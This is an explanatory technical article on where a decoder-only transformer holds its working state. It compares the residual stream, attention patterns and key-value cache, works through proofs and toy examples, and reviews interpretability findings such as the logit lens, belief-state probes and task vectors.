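# Where a transformer keeps its working state: the residual stream, attention patterns and the key-value cache

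## What does a transformer compute and keep as it reads and writes text?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. To generate text, a program runs the model, picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Along the way, the model has to hold intermediate results, such as that "it" refers to a chicken and not to a road. Together, these results are its working state.

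Most large language models today are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The original transformer was a translation system with an encoder for the source text and a decoder for the translation. Models that generate text use roughly just the decoder, so they are called decoder-only.

### One model, drawn as a grid

A decoder-only transformer is easiest to understand as a grid. Text runs from left to right, with one position for each token, and layers stack from bottom to top. A small version of GPT-3 has 12 layers and the largest has 96, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126. In each cell of the grid, the model computes a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ was 512 in the 2017 transformer and is 16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026)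 draws this grid with lines showing what each cell depends on. The lines come only from directly below and from below to the left, so information never flows downward or from right to left.

Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $L$ for the number of layers. All the vectors of one position, from bottom to top, make up its column. (The notation is close to the one that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use.) A column starts with a table lookup. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model takes the row that belongs to the token $t_i$:

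$$x_i^0 = W_E[t_i]$$

Some models add a second vector here that encodes the position number. Others bring word order in later, inside attention.

Each layer then does two things to the vector. First its attention heads, $H$ of them working side by side, fetch material from this position and earlier ones. Then a small two-matrix network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms what is there:

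$$\tilde{x}_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_i^{l,h}$$

$$x_i^l = \tilde{x}_i^l + \text{MLP}^l(\tilde{x}_i^l), \qquad \text{MLP}^l(x) = g(x W_{in}^l)\, W_{out}^l$$

$g$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The MLP processes one position at a time, and only attention uses information from other positions.

Both steps add to the vector rather than overwriting it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each position has one such vector, and every layer reads it and adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, and they saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this. They worked with toy models of at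 most two layers and no MLPs, so their findings about particular heads need checking in larger models. The additive structure is part of the architecture's definition, so it doesn't need that check.

### What an attention head does

A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual vector of each position, with three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i^{l-1} W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i^{l-1} W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i^{l-1} W_V$$

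(Each head in each layer has its own matrices; the formulas drop those labels to stay readable.) The query $q_i$ stands for what position $i$ looks for. The key $k_i$ is what later queries match against, and the value $v_i$ is what the position hands over when a match occurs. To find out how well position $j$ fits the query of position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divides it by the square root of their length $d_h$, and passes all such scores through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights with a sum of one:

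$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The weights $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,i}$ are that head's attention pattern at position $i$. The head averages the values with these weights, and the matrix $W_O$ turns the average back into a vector of $d$ numbers so that it can be included in the sum. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head at "it" might put most of its weight on "chicken" and "road", because at that point the pronoun could refer to either.

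Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while values and $W_O$ determine what it reads from them and how it writes that into the stream.

The sums run only over $j \le i$, a restriction called the causal mask. In practice the hardware computes the scores for every pair of positions in one matrix multiplication and then sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Training requires the mask because a model learns by predicting the next token at every position of a text, and the task would be trivial if the model had access to later tokens. As a side effect, later tokens cannot change an earlier column, which matters a great deal for storage. Once the model has computed the column for the fifth token, that column stays the same however long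 the text becomes.

At the top, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last residual vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(x_i^L W_U)$$

The formulas omit layer normalization, which modern models use to rescale each vector before attention, before the MLP and once more after the last layer. This rescaling works within a single position, so it doesn't affect which positions can read from which others.

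### Prefill and decoding

A model in use works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are already known, so the hardware can compute layer 1 for every position in parallel, then layer 2, and so on up to the last layer. Prefill ends with a probability distribution at the prompt's last position, from which the program picks the first new token.

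From then on tokens come one at a time, and this phase is decoding. A new token adds one column to the right edge of the grid. To compute it, each head needs the query of the new position, which is cheap, and the keys and values of all earlier positions, which would be expensive to work out again. Because of the mask they would also come out exactly as before. So the program stores every key and value when the model first computes it, and looks it up afterwards. That store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. With it, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes the procedure, each decoding step sends only the new token through the layers. (The paper speaks of cached hidden states, as engineers often do. Strictly, the cache holds keys and values, which are projections of the residual vectors.)

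Once the model has computed a position's keys and values at every layer and its output distribution at the top, an ordinary inference program discards that position's residual vectors. It also discards the queries, since only position $i$ ever uses $q_i$, along with the attention patterns, the inner activations of the MLPs and, once it has picked a token, the probabilities. It keeps the chosen token, as part of the text, and the keys and values at every layer. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and its keys and values at each layer are together as wide as two residual vectors, so the program stores $2 \times 96 \times 12{,}288$, or about 2.4 million, numbers for each position. Many newer models have several heads share one set of keys and values, so they store less for their size.

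Prefill and decoding apply the same formulas to the same inputs and differ only in the order of the work, so in exact arithmetic they give identical results. The same is true of running with a cache and recomputing the whole text at every step. On real hardware, the results can differ slightly because of rounding. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open models (LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B) on school mathematics problems, once with the cache and once without. With numbers stored in 16 bits, every pair of outputs diverged within 128 tokens, even when the program always took the most probable token. This happened because the two methods add up the same terms in a different order, which changes the last digits in 16-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, both runs produced the same tokens.

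That test counts two texts as divergent if even one token differs, and the texts continue differently after that first change, so a 100% divergence rate is weak evidence about the size of the numerical error. The paper's title is stronger than its result warrants. The model has the same information whether it uses the cache or recomputes. Still, anyone who compares a cached run with a recomputed one should expect small differences unrelated to content.

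### Which layers can read which results

Layer $l$ computes its keys and values from $x_j^{l-1}$, the residual vector that layer $l-1$ outputs. So if a result first appears in the output of layer $n$ at some position, later positions can read it through attention only from layer $n+1$ upward, and only while it stays in the stream. Much of the argument about working state depends on this access rule.

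The blogger nostalgebraist explains the rule in *information flow in transformers* with a programming analogy. In this analogy, the model is a function that a program calls once for each token. The function can access a series of memory blocks in a fixed order, each with one cell for each position. A call for position $i$ computes a little, writes its result into cell $i$ of the first block, and then reads that block's cells up to and including its own. It then does the same with each later block, and it must visit every block exactly once, in order. Each block holds the keys and values for one layer, and during generation the blocks' contents are the KV cache.

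To predict "dog" after "Fido is a", the call for "a" needs the information that a dog's name appeared earlier. It can get this from the first block, but the entries there are crude. Every call writes to the first block before it reads anything, so the entries for "Fido" and "is" each reflect only that one word. Entries in the second block also draw on one round of reading the preceding words. Entries in a block near the end reflect almost the whole computation, but a call that reads them has very few layers left to use the information.

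During decoding, the bottom layer can read only the first block, even though every block already holds finished entries for "Fido" and "is" by the time the model starts on "a". This restriction comes from training, where the whole text is available from the start and the hardware processes all positions in parallel, one layer at a time, just as in prefill. This works only if nothing in a low layer depends on a higher layer at an earlier position. If the first layer at "is" could read the sixteenth layer at "Fido", the machine would have to finish the column for "Fido" before it could begin the column for "is", and so on through thousands of tokens. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) give the same explanation in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, and their model, which lacks the restriction, has to process its training text token by token.

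This rule can lead a model to misread ordinary language. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. They draw on experiments by Lepori and others, which found that in the model Gemma 2 9B the vector at "bank" is ambiguous in the shallow layers and settles on the riverside meaning only in the deep ones. The shallow layers at every later position can therefore read only the ambiguous version. If a question about a cash machine follows, those layers can adopt the financial meaning before the model reaches the layers that can read the resolved one. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often, but the wiring that causes it is the same.

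Biran and others found something similar with questions that take two steps of reasoning. Sometimes a model completes the first step in such a late layer that too few layers remain for the second. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) reports that when they fed the vector from the late layer back into an earlier one, the model corrected up to 66% of these failures.

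### More than the token passes on

When a transformer generates a token, the new position has the same access to earlier intermediate results with or without a key-value cache. A program without a cache discards all its intermediate results after each token, so from outside, generation looks like the series of fresh starts that many people picture. But on its next run, the program recomputes the keys and values of every earlier position, and attention at the new position reads them. A cache stores these keys and values so that the program doesn't have to recompute them.

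Tirosh and colleagues set out the two channels between positions explicitly. In the notation used here, for an earlier position $j$ and a later position $i$:

$$\text{attention:} \quad x_j^{l} \to x_i^{l+1} \qquad\qquad \text{token:} \quad x_j^L \to p_j \to t_{j+1} \to x_{j+1}^0$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000, the token channel carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, per token. Attention, by contrast, can draw on millions of stored numbers from each earlier position, though only experiments can show how much of this a later position uses.

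The belief that a transformer starts fresh at each token is partly right, because information can pass from higher layers to lower ones only through the tokens the model writes. No layer comes after the last one, so what it adds at a position can affect later positions only through the choice of the next token. Results from the middle layers do reach later positions through attention, but only in the layers above the one that produced them. The bottom layers can use these results only if the model writes them out as text, which is one reason why spelling out intermediate steps before answering helps a model.

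When a model has computed a result from a text but not yet written it down, is that result held in the residual stream, the attention pattern, or the cached keys and values? Which of these should someone examine or alter to explain what the model writes next?

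## Which of its parts counts as the state in the strict sense?

Researchers give three answers to that question. One puts the residual stream first, another the key-value cache, and a third the attention pattern.

### The three accounts and who holds them

Elhage and colleagues put the residual stream first. Because a layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, they liken the stream's dimensions to memory. On this view keys and queries are only steps in a calculation, because the score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on nothing but the two residual vectors and fixed weights:

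$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$$

One could run a transformer without ever forming a key, though it would be very slow.

The 2026 paper on KV-Direct, an inference scheme, takes this view much further, arguing that the key-value cache is entirely redundant and that information can reside only in the residual stream. If so, a program could discard the keys and values and rebuild them when needed from one stored residual vector per token.

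Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, treats the cache as the state. In control theory, a system's state is whatever one must know about it now to predict how it will respond to later inputs. The cache fits this definition because it is what the system carries from one token to the next, so it does more than save time. Pakniyat calls it a "minimal sufficient statistic" of the past inputs.

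The attention-first account is more a working habit than a stated thesis, common to people who explain a model mainly by where its heads attend and why. The best argument for it builds on the distinction Elhage and colleagues draw between where a head reads and what it moves. The matrix $W_V W_O$, which determines what the head moves, is fixed after training, so the attention pattern is the only part of the head's mechanism that varies with the text. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalization, freezing all the patterns would make the rest of the model a linear function of the token embeddings. You could then learn from the patterns how the model combines its tokens, but not which tokens they are.

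### What a state has to do

Let $S$ be some quantity that a program stores after reading the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$. It is a sufficient state if there are functions $F_1, F_2, \dots$, the same for every text, that yield all later output distributions from $S$ and the tokens still to come:

$$p_{n+m} = F_m\big(S,\; t_{n+1}, \dots, t_{n+m}\big) \qquad \text{for every } m \ge 1$$

If $S$ is the state, the model must respond in the same way to any two texts that leave the same $S$ behind, whatever comes next. A single pair of texts with the same $S$ and different responses is enough to refute a candidate.

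The definition concerns later tokens. A transformer also computes up through its layers within a single pass, and one can ask what determines the rest of that pass. A quantity can be a state for the computation through the layers without being a state for the next token. Pakniyat complains that control theorists routinely conflate the two, and the dispute over whether the residual stream or the cache is the state involves the same confusion.

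### Up through the layers

Take the residual vectors of all positions at one layer, $X^l = (x_1^l, \dots, x_n^l)$. Together they fix the next-token distribution $p_n$, and the proof is short. Layer $l+1$ computes $x_i^{l+1}$ from $x_1^l, \dots, x_i^l$ and fixed weights alone. So $X^l$ determines $X^{l+1}$, which determines $X^{l+2}$, and so on up to $X^L$, whose last vector gives $p_n = \text{softmax}(x_n^L W_U)$. (Models that encode word order inside attention also need each vector's position number, which its place in the list supplies.)

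No step in this proof refers back to the tokens, a lower layer or an old attention pattern. At the top, only $x_n^L$ feeds the prediction, so the rest of $X^L$ is unnecessary. At lower layers, the proof uses all $n$ vectors.

The proof, however, stops at $p_n$. When the next token arrives, its column starts at the bottom of the grid. By the access rule, its first layer reads keys and values made from $X^0$, its second layer reads those made from $X^1$, and so on. If a program has stored only $X^{20}$, the new column's first twenty layers have no keys and values from earlier tokens to read.

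### Along the tokens

Let $C_n$ be the cache of keys and values for positions 1 to $n$ in every head at every layer. Pakniyat proves that $C_n$ and the next token together determine everything that follows.

The first part of the proof works upward from the bottom layer to show that appending a token leaves all earlier columns unchanged, so the cache stays valid.

The second part builds the new column. It starts from the embedding of $t_{n+1}$, and at each layer the only things the heads need from earlier positions are the keys and values in $C_n$. This carries the column to the top, where the model reads off a distribution, and the new keys and values join the cache:

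$$p_{n+1} = \eta(C_n, t_{n+1}), \qquad C_{n+1} = \varphi(C_n, t_{n+1})$$

Applying $\varphi$ and $\eta$ repeatedly gives every later distribution, as the definition requires. However, $C_n$ doesn't directly give $p_n$, the prediction the model has just made, because the top residual vector at position $n$ never enters the cache. A program that has lost $p_n$ has to go back to $C_{n-1}$ and run $t_n$ through the layers again.

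The result covers only text that fits in the context window, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 small, Pakniyat's running example. When the window is full, the paper's generation rule drops the oldest token. In GPT-2, every remaining token then gets a new position number, so the old keys and values no longer match what a fresh computation would produce.

The proof also doesn't justify the word "minimal". It shows that the cache is exact, but in general something smaller would also do. Suppose that training had left one head with an output matrix $W_O$ of zeros. The program would still store that head's keys and values, which would differ from text to text but could never change an output. A minimal statistic would not distinguish two texts that the model would treat identically whatever text followed.

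### A model small enough to work by hand

Neither the last position's vector alone nor the attention pattern counts as the state in the strict sense. A tiny transformer provides a counterexample to both. It has one layer, one head and no MLP, and each vector is a single number. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are all 1. The vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with embeddings $+1$, $-1$ and $0$.

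Give the model the texts "A C" and "B C". In both, the last position enters the layer with the vector 0. Its query is therefore 0, every score is 0, and the softmax assigns the weights (0.5, 0.5). The head's output is

$$\text{A C:}\quad 0.5 \cdot (+1) + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{B C:}\quad 0.5 \cdot (-1) + 0.5 \cdot 0 = -0.5$$

If the output layer scores the three tokens as $x$, $-x$ and 0, the model gives A a probability of 51% after "A C" and 19% after "B C". The last position's vector at the start of the layer is the same for both texts, and so is the attention pattern at both positions, so even together they don't determine the prediction. The predictions differ only because the value at position 1 differs. That value is in the cache and comes from the residual stream at the same position.

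Once the layer has finished, the last vector does differ between the two texts, since it is 0.5 or $-0.5$, and this is enough to predict the next token. But suppose we append another C. The new position also has a query of 0, so it spreads its weight evenly over three values, $\pm 1$, 0 and 0, and gets $\pm 1/3$. If we instead remove position 1 and keep the whole finished column of position 2, which contains 0 at the bottom and $\pm 0.5$ at the top, the new position gets 0 for both texts, because the head makes its values from the bottom vectors. An observer could still use the $\pm 0.5$ to work out which text the model had read, but the model cannot continue from it because it sits above the only layer that could have read it.

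Another weakness of the attention pattern as a candidate for storage is that no later position reads it. Once a head has computed its average at a position, the pattern there affects later computation only through that average.

### Does one vector per token replace the cache?

KV-Direct's developers tested their claim on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In the first test they recorded the residual vectors entering each layer, multiplied them by the key and value matrices, and compared the results with the cache. In every layer with ordinary full attention, the difference was exactly zero, at every text length and number format they tried. (Most of the layers in Gemma 3-4B attend only to a window of recent tokens. There the values matched, but the keys did not, because the position numbers were off.)

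They then had each model write 30 tokens in reply to one prompt, once with the cache and once recomputing the whole text for every token. Each of the six models produced the same 30 tokens both ways.

Their last test was activation patching. In the donor prompt they asked for the capital of Australia, and in the target prompt they asked which language people speak in France. At each layer in turn, they replaced the target's residual vectors with the donor's and ran the remaining layers. The target run then produced "Canberra", and its output distribution was identical to the donor's (a KL divergence of zero). This held at all 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M and all 24 of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The developers concluded that the residual stream is a complete state at every depth.

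All three results follow from the way a transformer works. A key is the residual vector times $W_K$, so recomputing it should give the same key. Running with and without a cache gives the same tokens because earlier columns never change. The patching result confirms the proof about $X^l$ numerically, since every number the upper layers use after the swap comes from the donor. A nonzero difference in any of these tests would have revealed a bug or a rounding error, not a second place where information is stored.

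The patching result also depends on replacing the vectors at all positions. Both questions end with a question mark, so the vectors at the last position are identical at the bottom of the grid, and swapping only those would have had no effect there. The test also examines only one output distribution. If the target model had continued generating with its own cache in the layers below the patch, later tokens would have drawn on both prompts.

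The 30-token test is weak evidence about rounding. Chodavarapu and Xu's cached and uncached runs always diverged within 128 tokens, but they report a flip rate of only about 1% in a follow-up with 32 tokens per problem. Their figures are hard to reconcile, since the average KL divergence is above 10 in the main experiment and about 0.11 in the follow-up. Still, six matching runs of 30 tokens are compatible with small rounding differences.

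Chodavarapu and Xu also used patching but reached the opposite conclusion to KV-Direct's developers. At the first generated token, they copied residual vectors from the cached run into the uncached one, and the gap between the runs did not close. When they patched all layers at once, it grew by about 3 to 5%. They inferred that the difference is in the cache, not the residual stream. But an uncached run recomputes every column for every new token, so the patch could affect later tokens only if it changed the choice of the first. It could therefore do little to the rest of the run, wherever the difference came from. They concede that their argument works by elimination and that someone still has to patch the cache directly.

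For Gemma 3-4B, storing enough residual vectors to rebuild the key-value cache directly takes 25% more memory than storing the cache itself. The keys and values at each layer come from a different residual vector, so each token needs 34 vectors of 2,560 two-byte numbers, or 174,080 bytes. The cache takes 34 layers × 4 key-value heads × 256 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes, or 139,264 bytes per token. The 27-fold saving that the developers advertise assumes that a program can store one 5,120-byte residual vector per token in place of the cache. Their memory formula counts a single vector for all layers, but their algorithm stores residual vectors by layer.

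The same arithmetic for the other models, in bytes per token, shows how much depends on the design:

| Model | One residual vector | KV cache | Residual vectors for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 1,152 | 23,040 | 34,560 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,792 | 12,288 | 43,008 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2,048 | 114,688 | 57,344 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3,072 | 28,672 | 86,016 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 5,120 | 139,264 | 174,080 |

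The sixth model, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, has the same dimensions as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only Qwen3-0.6B would save memory by storing a residual vector for every layer.

Suppose the program keeps only one vector per token, $x_j^m$ for every position $j$ at one layer $m$. One multiplication gives the keys and values for layer $m+1$. For layer $m+2$ the program needs $x_j^{m+1}$, so it has to run layer $m+1$, including attention, over the entire text, and then continue upward in the same way. It can't recover the keys and values for layer $m$ and below, because $x_j^m$ is a sum of everything the lower layers wrote, and the sum alone doesn't determine its terms.

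The exception is $m = 0$, where there are no layers below. But $x_j^0$ is the embedding of the token, so the token's number in the vocabulary would work equally well and takes two to four bytes instead of 5,120. Rebuilding the cache from that number means running the model over the whole text again. The developers acknowledge that their prototype works by full recomputation, which explains why it reproduced every token of the full-cache output, while five methods that delete parts of the cache reproduced between 5% and 28%. Those methods had lost information about the text that a full rerun still has. The developers also report that recomputing keys and values can be faster than fetching them from memory, but their formula for the work involved covers only the two multiplications at each layer and leaves out computing the residual vector they require.

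### Identifying a text and continuing it

One vector might be enough, because it may identify the whole text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts almost always produce different vectors at the last position of the top layer.

Their proof considers the squared distance between the final vectors of two given texts as a function of the model's weights. Under mild assumptions, such as a smooth activation function in the MLP, this function is real-analytic, which means that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different vectors. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of choosing weights in that set, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights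 into it. They also made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector. The toy model above ignores word order, so "A C C" and "C A C" end in the same vector, 1/3. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the toy model's weights are hand-picked.

The theorem applies to real numbers, but programs store rounded ones. A vector of 5,120 bytes has 40,960 bits. At 17 bits per token, there are more possible texts of 2,500 tokens than there are such vectors, so some of those texts must share a vector. One vector therefore cannot be a lossless record of an arbitrarily long text. However, most texts of that length would be gibberish, and collisions between texts that people write may never occur.

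Even where the theorem applies, recovering the text from the vector requires a decoding method. Nikolaou and colleagues offer an algorithm, SIPIT, that uses the vectors of all positions at one layer to recover the text from left to right. Given the first $t-1$ tokens, it tries tokens from the vocabulary at position $t$, runs the model on each candidate, and keeps the one whose vector matches. The number of steps grows linearly with the text's length. For the last vector alone, they show that an answer exists but leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the all-positions problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

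Strictly by the definition, then, the last vector of a typical model is a sufficient state for any text short enough to avoid collisions, because the function $F$ could decode the text from it and run the model again. Transformers don't generate the next token this way. In ordinary decoding, the model reads keys and values layer by layer, and if they are missing, it can't use the last vector in their place, even though an observer could infer them from it.

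### Why sufficiency cannot settle the matter

The simplest sufficient state is the text itself. Pakniyat also proves that when the string is cut to the length of the window, the probability of each possible next string depends only on the current one. At 17 bits per token, a text of 1,000 tokens takes up about 2 kilobytes. Gemma 3-4B's cache for that text takes up 139 megabytes, but everything in it can be recomputed from the text.

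A working state should contain the model's intermediate results once the model has worked them out, and the text doesn't. A reader can work out what "it" refers to from the string "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", but the string doesn't contain that answer. The sufficiency criterion doesn't rule out the text, because it puts no limit on how much work $F$ may do.

Later positions receive only the cached key $x_j W_K$ and value $x_j W_V$ computed from an earlier residual vector $x_j$, and these can contain much less information than the vector itself. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the keys and values of one position at one layer come to 256 numbers, computed from a vector of 896, so at least 640 independent directions of that vector are lost. Later positions can't read a result stored in those directions at that layer, apart from its slight effect on the normalization that rescales the vector.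 The position's own MLP can still read the result and move it into directions that a higher layer does pass on. If that never happens, the result can affect later text only through the choice of the next token. In Gemma 3-4B, the keys and values come to 2,048 numbers, computed from a vector of 2,560, so fewer directions are lost. In Qwen3-0.6B, the keys and values contain twice as many numbers as the vector, so nothing need be lost.

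This gives the cache account an advantage when the question is what an earlier position contributes to later ones. Decoding a fact from the residual vector at "chicken" shows that the fact is there, but not that any later position can access it. Later positions can access a fact in the cache, though their queries may give it no weight. Showing that the model uses the fact requires intervening on the stored quantity and observing whether the output changes.

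The layer where a result first becomes readable also matters. By the access rule, later positions have fewer layers in which to use a result that first appears in layer 30 than one that first appears in layer 5. A result's location should therefore include both a position and a layer, since "the residual stream" or "the cache" is too coarse.

The computation needed to read a fact also depends on where it is read from. If the fact lies along a single direction of one residual vector, reading it takes one dot product. Reading it from the text requires running the model up to the layer where the fact appears. Reading it from the last vector alone may require a search for which Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient algorithm.

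## What has been found in the residual stream?

Researchers can read many of a model's results from the residual vector, each along a single direction. In small transformers, they have decoded a running estimate of the hidden process behind the text. In Claude models, they have found the unspoken middle step of a two-step question and changed the answer by changing that step.

### Channels between layers

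Elhage and colleagues proposed that heads and MLPs communicate through subspaces of the stream. In GPT-2 small, for example, a head's value vectors have 64 numbers and the residual vectors have 768, so the head's output stays within a 64-dimensional subspace, whatever the text. Later heads read through equally narrow matrices. Multiplying an earlier head's $W_O$ by a later head's $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ shows whether the later head can read what the earlier one wrote. A large product means they share a channel, even when many layers lie in between, while a product close to zero means almost nothing passes directly between them.

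Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, showed that these channels can be very narrow. In GPT-2 they found a three-dimensional subspace that heads use to pick out list items by position. A long list crowds this subspace, and the model has trouble copying the right item. They improved accuracy on a list-recall task, often by more than 20%, by editing the internal vectors or the weights involved.

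A model's weights show what one part of the model can pass to another. Researchers decode the residual vectors to learn what that part does pass on when the model processes a particular text.

### The logit lens and the linearity objection

The simplest decoder is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist published in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and feeds an intermediate vector straight into the model's own output layer, including the final normalization:

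$$\text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x_i^l)\, W_U\big)$$

The result is the distribution the model would produce if the layers above $l$ added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. At the end of "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The model seems to identify the animal first and then retrieve its number of legs.

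Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of all the layers' contributions and an intermediate vector is a partial sum. This is a common explanation for why an output layer that learned to decode top-layer vectors would also work on a vector from layer 26. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that being a partial sum doesn't guarantee that it will work. If you add a vector $v$ at layer 10, every later layer receives a different input and contributes something different, so the final vector doesn't simply change by $v$.

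A layer that works on a single number shows the problem. If its MLP is $\max(0, x)$, the layer turns $x$ into $x + \max(0, x)$, so an input of $-1$ gives an output of $-1$. Adding 0.5 to that input raises the output by 0.5, but adding 3, six times as much, raises it by 5, ten times as much. Hewitt also points out that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense, because its latest vector is a weighted sum of all layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last and zero on the rest.

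*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) is consistent with this. For several open models, Golden constructs a linear system that reproduces the next-token prediction for a given text almost exactly. The system is specific to that text, so it doesn't give a lens the single direction for "spider" that it needs to work in every text.

Hewitt's argument removes one reason to trust the logit lens before testing it. It does not refute the experimental results, and Hewitt accepts that adding a vector to the stream often changes behavior as intended. How far to trust each decoder therefore depends on how well it performs in tests.

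### A predictor's beliefs

Researchers can also fit a decoder to data. One such decoder, a linear probe, is a weighted sum of the numbers in a residual vector, with weights trained to predict a label such as the language of a text. If researchers try enough labels, a probe can find information that the model never uses. It therefore helps to know in advance what information the model should keep. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) built a setting where they could work this out from theory.

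They generated text with hidden Markov models. Such a process has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts over. A predictor sees the digits but not the state. The best it can do is to keep a probability for each state, called its belief $\eta$, and update this with every token $x$ it reads:

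$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one particular state to another. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Before any digit arrives, the three states are equally likely. Working through the formula for two short texts gives:

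| Digits read | Belief: 0 is due | Belief: 1 is due | Belief: a random digit is due | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance of another 1 after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose information needed one step later. By the definition above, the belief is a sufficient state for this process, but the next-token distribution isn't.

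Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer with four layers, one head per layer, and residual vectors of 64 numbers. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that arise from all possible texts form a fractal. They recorded the final-layer residual vector $a$ for every input and used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that best fit $b \approx Wa + c$, where $b$ is the correct belief. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed into the center of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary vectors.

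In a second process, RRXOR, many of the 36 possible beliefs imply the same next-token probabilities. The map failed on every single layer, including the final one, and worked only when the vectors from all layers were joined into one. This result is less secure, because the longer vector gives the regression several times as many numbers to fit with and the held-out test the paper describes is for Mess3. It still makes sense, since the top layer only has to hold what the next token depends on. Distinctions that matter later can disappear before the top layer, because later positions can read them from lower layers. On this evidence, the belief is spread across the layers at a position, so it is closer to what the cache preserves than to any one residual vector.

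Shai and colleagues go further and suggest that ideal prediction requires each position's column to contain everything about the past that bears on the future. This is a theorem for a recurrent network, which can use only its latest state. They admit that it is much less obvious for a transformer. There is good reason to doubt it, because a transformer can retrieve information from earlier positions through attention and so doesn't need to store everything relevant in each column.

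Attention also limits how a transformer can compute the belief. Exact updating multiplies by one matrix per token, in order, whereas an attention head adds up contributions from separate positions. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Shai and colleagues (2025) found that the first attention layer performs a restricted form of the update that fits this limit, and that later layers refine it. They could predict the attention pattern and the geometry of the resulting vectors from the theory.

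The 2024 experiments decode vectors without altering them, and Shai and colleagues say it is an open question whether their models have anything like a circuit for Bayesian updating. Their processes also generate only two or three different tokens. The results show that next-token training can produce a detailed record of a hidden process in the stream, but not how much of such a record a large model would use.

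### One vector that carries a task

Experiments on in-context learning gave some of the first causal evidence about what the residual stream holds. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a model infers from the examples that it should name the capital. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the residual vector at the last arrow in an intermediate layer, which they called a task vector, and copied it to the arrow of a prompt that had a new query and no examples. The model then performed the task on the new query with 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with the full list of examples, compared with only 10 to 20% when it had neither examples nor a copied vector.

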